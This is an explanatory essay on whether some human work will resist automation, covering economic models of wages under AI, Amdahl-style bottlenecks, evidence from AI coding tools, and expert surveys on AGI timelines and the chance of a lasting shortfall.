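In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and bars them from leaving therapeutic decisions to AI. They may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling. Even if a program outperformed every therapist in the state, the law would keep it from treating patients there.

Jobs sometimes stay human even without such a ban. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang give the example of London Underground drivers, who earned close to twice the national median even though technology that could at least partly replace them had existed for decades.

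Moral reasons can be stronger than a law, which a later parliament can repeal. Many people believe that only a person should send someone to prison, because a machine can't bear responsibility for the sentence. How long this belief protects judges' jobs depends on the reason for it. If people want human judges because they are fairer or explain themselves better, the case for them weakens as machines improve. But people who think that being judged by a fellow human matters in itself have no reason to change their minds when machines get better, though they may find the principle harder to defend if human judges make more mistakes than machines do.

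Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society keeps human after machines can do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They doubt that all of these jobs would last. If machines proved much fairer than human judges, leaving many decisions to people might become untenable. A congregation might also be unable to tell that its priest was a robot, especially if the robot made a few deliberate mistakes.

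### Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity

Korinek and Suh also built a mathematical model of how wages change as machines approach AGI. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises exponentially. The effect on wages depends on how many tasks there are at each level, and above all on whether there is a highest level.

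If there is a highest level of task complexity, machines eventually reach it and can do every task. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening in 20 years and in five, the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In the 20-year version, wages rise a little at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years.

If there is no highest level, some tasks always remain for people. In the simulation of this case, machines take on 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages keep rising at roughly the pace of the past century.

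In the second case, machines keep improving and eventually overtake people on every task you could name today. People stay employed because there are always harder tasks that machines haven't mastered yet. People could therefore have work for ever without a silicon ceiling, which requires at least one particular task that machines never master.

If the brain is a physical system, the complexity of human tasks probably has a maximum. Korinek and Suh consider this possibility because the brain's computing capacity is finite. Groups of people who work together for decades can do things that no single brain could, but their combined capacity is finite too. New occupations may not raise that maximum, because Korinek and Suh think they mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and trying again. But their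 model treats computing power as the only obstacle, and some tasks may be hard for machines because of missing data or poor methods.

Even an endless supply of human tasks doesn't guarantee good wages. When machines take over a task, the economy becomes more productive, which raises pay, but the people who used to do it have to compete for the tasks that remain, which lowers pay. Wages keep growing only if investors build new machines fast enough for people to remain scarce by comparison. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these results:

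| Share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none |

The numbers are illustrative, and no country has sustained wage growth of 18% a year. Faster automation helps workers up to a point, then hurts them, even though every row still has some tasks that only people can do.

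In another of their examples, the amount of capital is fixed at ten times that of labour. Pay starts to fall sharply when machines can do about 83% of tasks and ends up about 85% lower. By the time machines can do 91%, human labour earns no more than machines do, even though nobody has automated the last 9%. A silicon ceiling on those tasks would keep people employed, but it wouldn't by itself keep their pay high, because everyone else would be competing for the same work.

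Scarce resources make things worse for workers. Korinek and Suh repeat the simulation in which human tasks never run out, but add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of production. In this version, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines.

A government could keep wages up by reserving work for people. In the 20-year scenario, Korinek and Suh find that a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start to hold automation back in year 14. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced with full automation. Voters might accept reserving judges' work for people, but they would probably find it harder to accept the same policy in farming or medicine.

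### How a small remainder limits the gains

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a job that they can share. The same reasoning applies to AI and human work. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a job takes ten hours and machines can speed up nine of them. If they do that part ten times as fast, the job takes 1.9 hours, a gain of about 5.3 times. If they do it 100 times as fast, the job takes 1.09 hours, a gain of about 9.2 times. Even if they do it instantly, one hour of human work remains, so the gain can't exceed tenfold. If only a hundredth of the work stayed human, the limit would be a hundredfold.

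People can sometimes leave out the slow part of a job or replace it with something else, and Amdahl's law doesn't account for this. For example, Zornow's robot couldn't handle limp fabric, so he stiffened the fabric.

Ramani and Wang apply similar reasoning to whole economies. They imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes the writing 100 times as fast and does nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size, because people would still need buildings. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer if each activity starts out as half of the work. Something like this has already happened. Television sets have become cheap, while health care and education, which need a lot of labour, take up a growing share of spending.

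Ramani and Wang conclude that AI's hardest problems will determine how far it transforms the economy. In research, for example, if AI could summarise every scientific paper but people still had to move fluids between test tubes, their work would limit how soon the next paper appeared. Ramani and Wang therefore expect AI to resemble earlier inventions such as the steam engine, unless it can do every essential step.

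Their list of hard problems has held up only in part. In 2023, they quoted a claim that engineers had comprehensively failed to build AI drivers, but Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers. Robots' lack of dexterity is still a serious obstacle. Their main argument doesn't depend on which problems are hardest. It is an argument against explosive growth, and it leaves room for enormous change. A tenfold gain would equal about 78 years of growth at 3% a year, the fastest per-person rate that the richest economies have sustained.

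Software provides some of the best evidence of bottlenecks so far. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The figures below are for people who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

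| Stage of production | Output compared with developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people still having to review code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate that extra AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort. If a stage's output in their model rises by 0.5% when the previous stage delivers 1% more, they estimate that even an unlimited supply from the previous stage would raise its output by only 26%. This limit is much tighter than Amdahl's because they assume that nobody moves to the overloaded stage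 to help.

The developers chose whether to use AI, so some of the increase may come from people who took up a tool just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to account for this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. They couldn't measure code quality directly. If AI tools encourage people to write longer programs that do no more than shorter ones, lines of code would rise faster than releases even without a human bottleneck.

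None of this rules out AI doing the reviewing. Autocomplete only helped developers write code, while later agents also produced commits and pull requests or helped developers with them. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside a developer raised them by about 20%.

Another obstacle is that people may not use the extra software once it's released. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new programs rose sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in the three months after release didn't rise on any of the four marketplaces they studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People may also already have as many apps as they want, in which case even a perfect programmer couldn't do much to increase use.

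## How much probability forecasters give to a lasting shortfall

Surveys about the future of AI usually report a median date, the year by which respondents see an even chance of human-level AI. A median can leave out how many respondents doubt that human-level AI will ever arrive. If 60 of 100 researchers name 2050 and the other 40 think it will never happen, the median is still 2050.

### People who answer "never"

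*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of 170 people from 2012 and 2013. It asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, provided that science continued without a major disruption. Respondents could also tick "never". Two did so for the 10% chance, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages.

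About one respondent in six (28 of 170) thought the chance of human-level AI would never reach 90%, which implies at least a 10% chance of a lasting shortfall. Only seven thought a lasting shortfall at least as likely as not, and two were nearly sure of it.

A more recent poll found similarly few researchers who ruled out human-level AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 when AI would match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Only 3.9%, or four people, said it couldn't be done, while 22.3% said it had already happened. With so few respondents, the true share of such researchers who think it impossible could easily be anywhere from 1% to 10%. This is also a share of people rather than a probability, and a researcher who saw a 30% chance that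 AGI was impossible would probably still have picked a date.

Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of researchers in a large international survey thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI. The rest don't necessarily believe in a ceiling, since many of them may think AGI is likely but not inevitable.

### The other 20%

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed. It used the demanding definition described earlier, which leaves out physical work and sets a cost limit. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%, which implies a 20% chance that the panel won't reach that agreement this century.

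Panelists then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen before 2100. The median expert's answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date depends on the assumption, which is easy to forget when quoting it. An expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and 60% by 2065, so her even-odds date would be around 2057. Medians from many people don't always combine this neatly, but the group's true even-odds date is probably several years later than 2050.

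The remaining 20% covers every reason AGI might not appear before 2100, and a silicon ceiling is only one of them. Progress might be slow, with AI not meeting the standard until 2110. Governments might ban the research, or a war might end it. AI might do all the work but cost more than the definition allows, or the panelists might never agree that a system met the definition. If a forecaster gives 5% to a catastrophe, 5% to a lasting ban, 4% to arrival after 2100 and 3% to a dispute over cost or definitions, she has 3% left for a ceiling.

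The 80% doesn't rule out a ceiling either, because an expert could give AGI, on this definition, an 80% chance and still be certain that no robot will ever turn a frail patient in bed as well as a nurse does.

In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters answered a looser question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. They gave about a 20% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2100. By 2026, superforecasters' answers implied about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly double the earlier figure for 2050, but the chance of no AGI by 2100 had fallen only from 25% to 20%. The comparison is rough, because the definitions differ and only about 30 superforecasters answered the earlier question. Still, if the remaining 20% mostly reflected an expectation of slow progress, faster progress should have reduced it more. It may largely reflect possible wars or bans, how AGI is defined,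 or reluctance to go much above 80% on anything so far away.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It gathered answers for the latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

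AI Impacts asks about human-level performance in two ways. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt, and respondents must assume that science continues undisrupted. In theory, these conditions exclude the effects of wars, bans and customers' preferences, so the answers should be more relevant to whether there is a ceiling than the institute's 20% is.

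These are the years by which respondents, taken together, saw an even chance:

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In every survey, respondents put the date when machines could do every occupation decades after the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply. These answers are inconsistent if respondents take the questions literally. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

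Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are unsure why the gap is so large. The order of the questions may explain part of it. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asks about particular ones, such as surgeon, and asks respondents to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest jobs will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Despite the instructions, respondents may also be answering about what society would let machines do rather than what machines could do. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether researchers expected people to have AI that was better at everything and then leave it largely unused for generations.

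Taken at face value, the answers about occupations put almost half of the probability after this century, while the answers about tasks put the even-odds date only 16 years from now. People could cite the same survey to show that researchers expect a very long shortfall or to show the opposite. A more modest reading is that most respondents have no settled view about the distant future, and that their answers depend heavily on what the question brings to mind.

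AI Impacts' method of combining the answers also excludes the possibility of "never". Each respondent gives either probabilities for three dates or dates for three probabilities. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to those three points, then averages everyone's curves. All gamma curves eventually approach 100%. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance within ten years, 37% within 20 and 60% within 40, but thinks the chance will never pass 70%. A gamma curve that fits her three answers reaches 90% after a century and 99% after two, so her 30% chance of "never" is lost before the curves are averaged.

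### Doubts about scaling

The most quoted evidence of expert scepticism is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics and a fifth were students. Of those who answered the question about AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a body, so the 76% may also describe only part of the sample.

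These respondents doubted a particular method, and 62% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit logic and rules. The report's chapter on robots and other embodied AI describes "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines that match or outperform people. The phrase "current approaches" was also vague, because developers were starting to rely much more on reinforcement learning at the time. A respondent who doubted that bigger text predictors would be enough might have been more hopeful about the systems that followed.

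The Cybernews poll makes the distinction clearer because it asked about both. Playtech reports that 52.4% of the researchers (54 people) thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought present methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. Only four people in the whole poll called AGI impossible, so at least 50 of the 54 who thought a breakthrough was needed didn't rule out AGI. LeCun's position is much the same. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who give transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043, also expect it eventually.

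Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, considers a stall in AI progress possible but unlikely. A general ceiling below human level would require a permanent stall, so it can't be more likely than a stall. This reasoning doesn't apply to a ceiling on one kind of work, because AI could keep improving at everything else.

Bengio's report describes a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting specialists gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. A forecaster could doubt this acceleration without expecting progress to stop, because progress at the old speed would also count as a "no". At that speed, AI could still pass people at most work within a few decades.

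### Who answers

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that over half of the company's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff know more about AI, but they also have a stake in its success. They also mostly work at computers, and because respondents were asked about their own jobs, a programmer and a plumber who agreed about AI could still give different answers.

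Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Both groups accepted that AI might come to improve itself, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth.

The make-up of a panel therefore affects its median. The 277 experts in an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Wave 2* (2025), were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers, so fewer than half worked in computer science or industry. AI Impacts surveys only people who publish about AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such samples may contain too many optimists about the field. But leading companies now publish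 less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names, so it probably hears from too few of their staff, who tend to be the most optimistic, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Only a tenth of the people invited in 2024 replied, although *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the groups it could compare in the previous survey had replied at similar rates.

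The institute has also had trouble with wording. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and gave forecasters no way to reject all three, even if they expected less progress than in the slow scenario. Critics also noticed that the institute had confused panelists' predictions of how the panel would later judge progress with the probability of each scenario. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting the error. The question about AGI before 2100 also depends on how panelists will vote, but panelists answer it with a probability.

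### How their earlier forecasts turned out

In recent forecasts of what AI can do, experts have underestimated its progress more often than they have overestimated it. They underestimated AI at the mathematical olympiad and seem to have underestimated it in research mathematics too. In August and September 2025 the institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are famous open problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 60%. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

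The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and Alpöge released his proof with Claude about 14 months later. That doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong, but an expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have assigned less than 5% to those 14 months.

The institute's 2026 panel may also have underestimated progress on a much shorter forecast. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach on METR's test by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was about 18 minutes below the median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

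AI Impacts' respondents have also kept moving their dates earlier. Between 2016 and 2024, the year by which they gave machines even odds of doing every task moved from 2061 to 2042. Forecasters who use all their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. Four surveys are too few to prove a bias, especially as the respondents changed, but the trend suggests that the dates in the earlier surveys were too late.

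Not every group has been too cautious. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its survey about 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, far earlier than the institute's experts expect AGI.

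These results are a good reason to move forecasts of mathematics and programming earlier. They are weaker evidence about physical work, because only one of these questions covered it, the AI Impacts question about every task, and nobody can yet check those answers against events. The results also aren't direct evidence about "never", because every forecast scored so far had a deadline only a few years away. Someone who is excellent at predicting next year's test scores may have no special insight into whether machines will still be worse than nurses at washing a patient in 2100.
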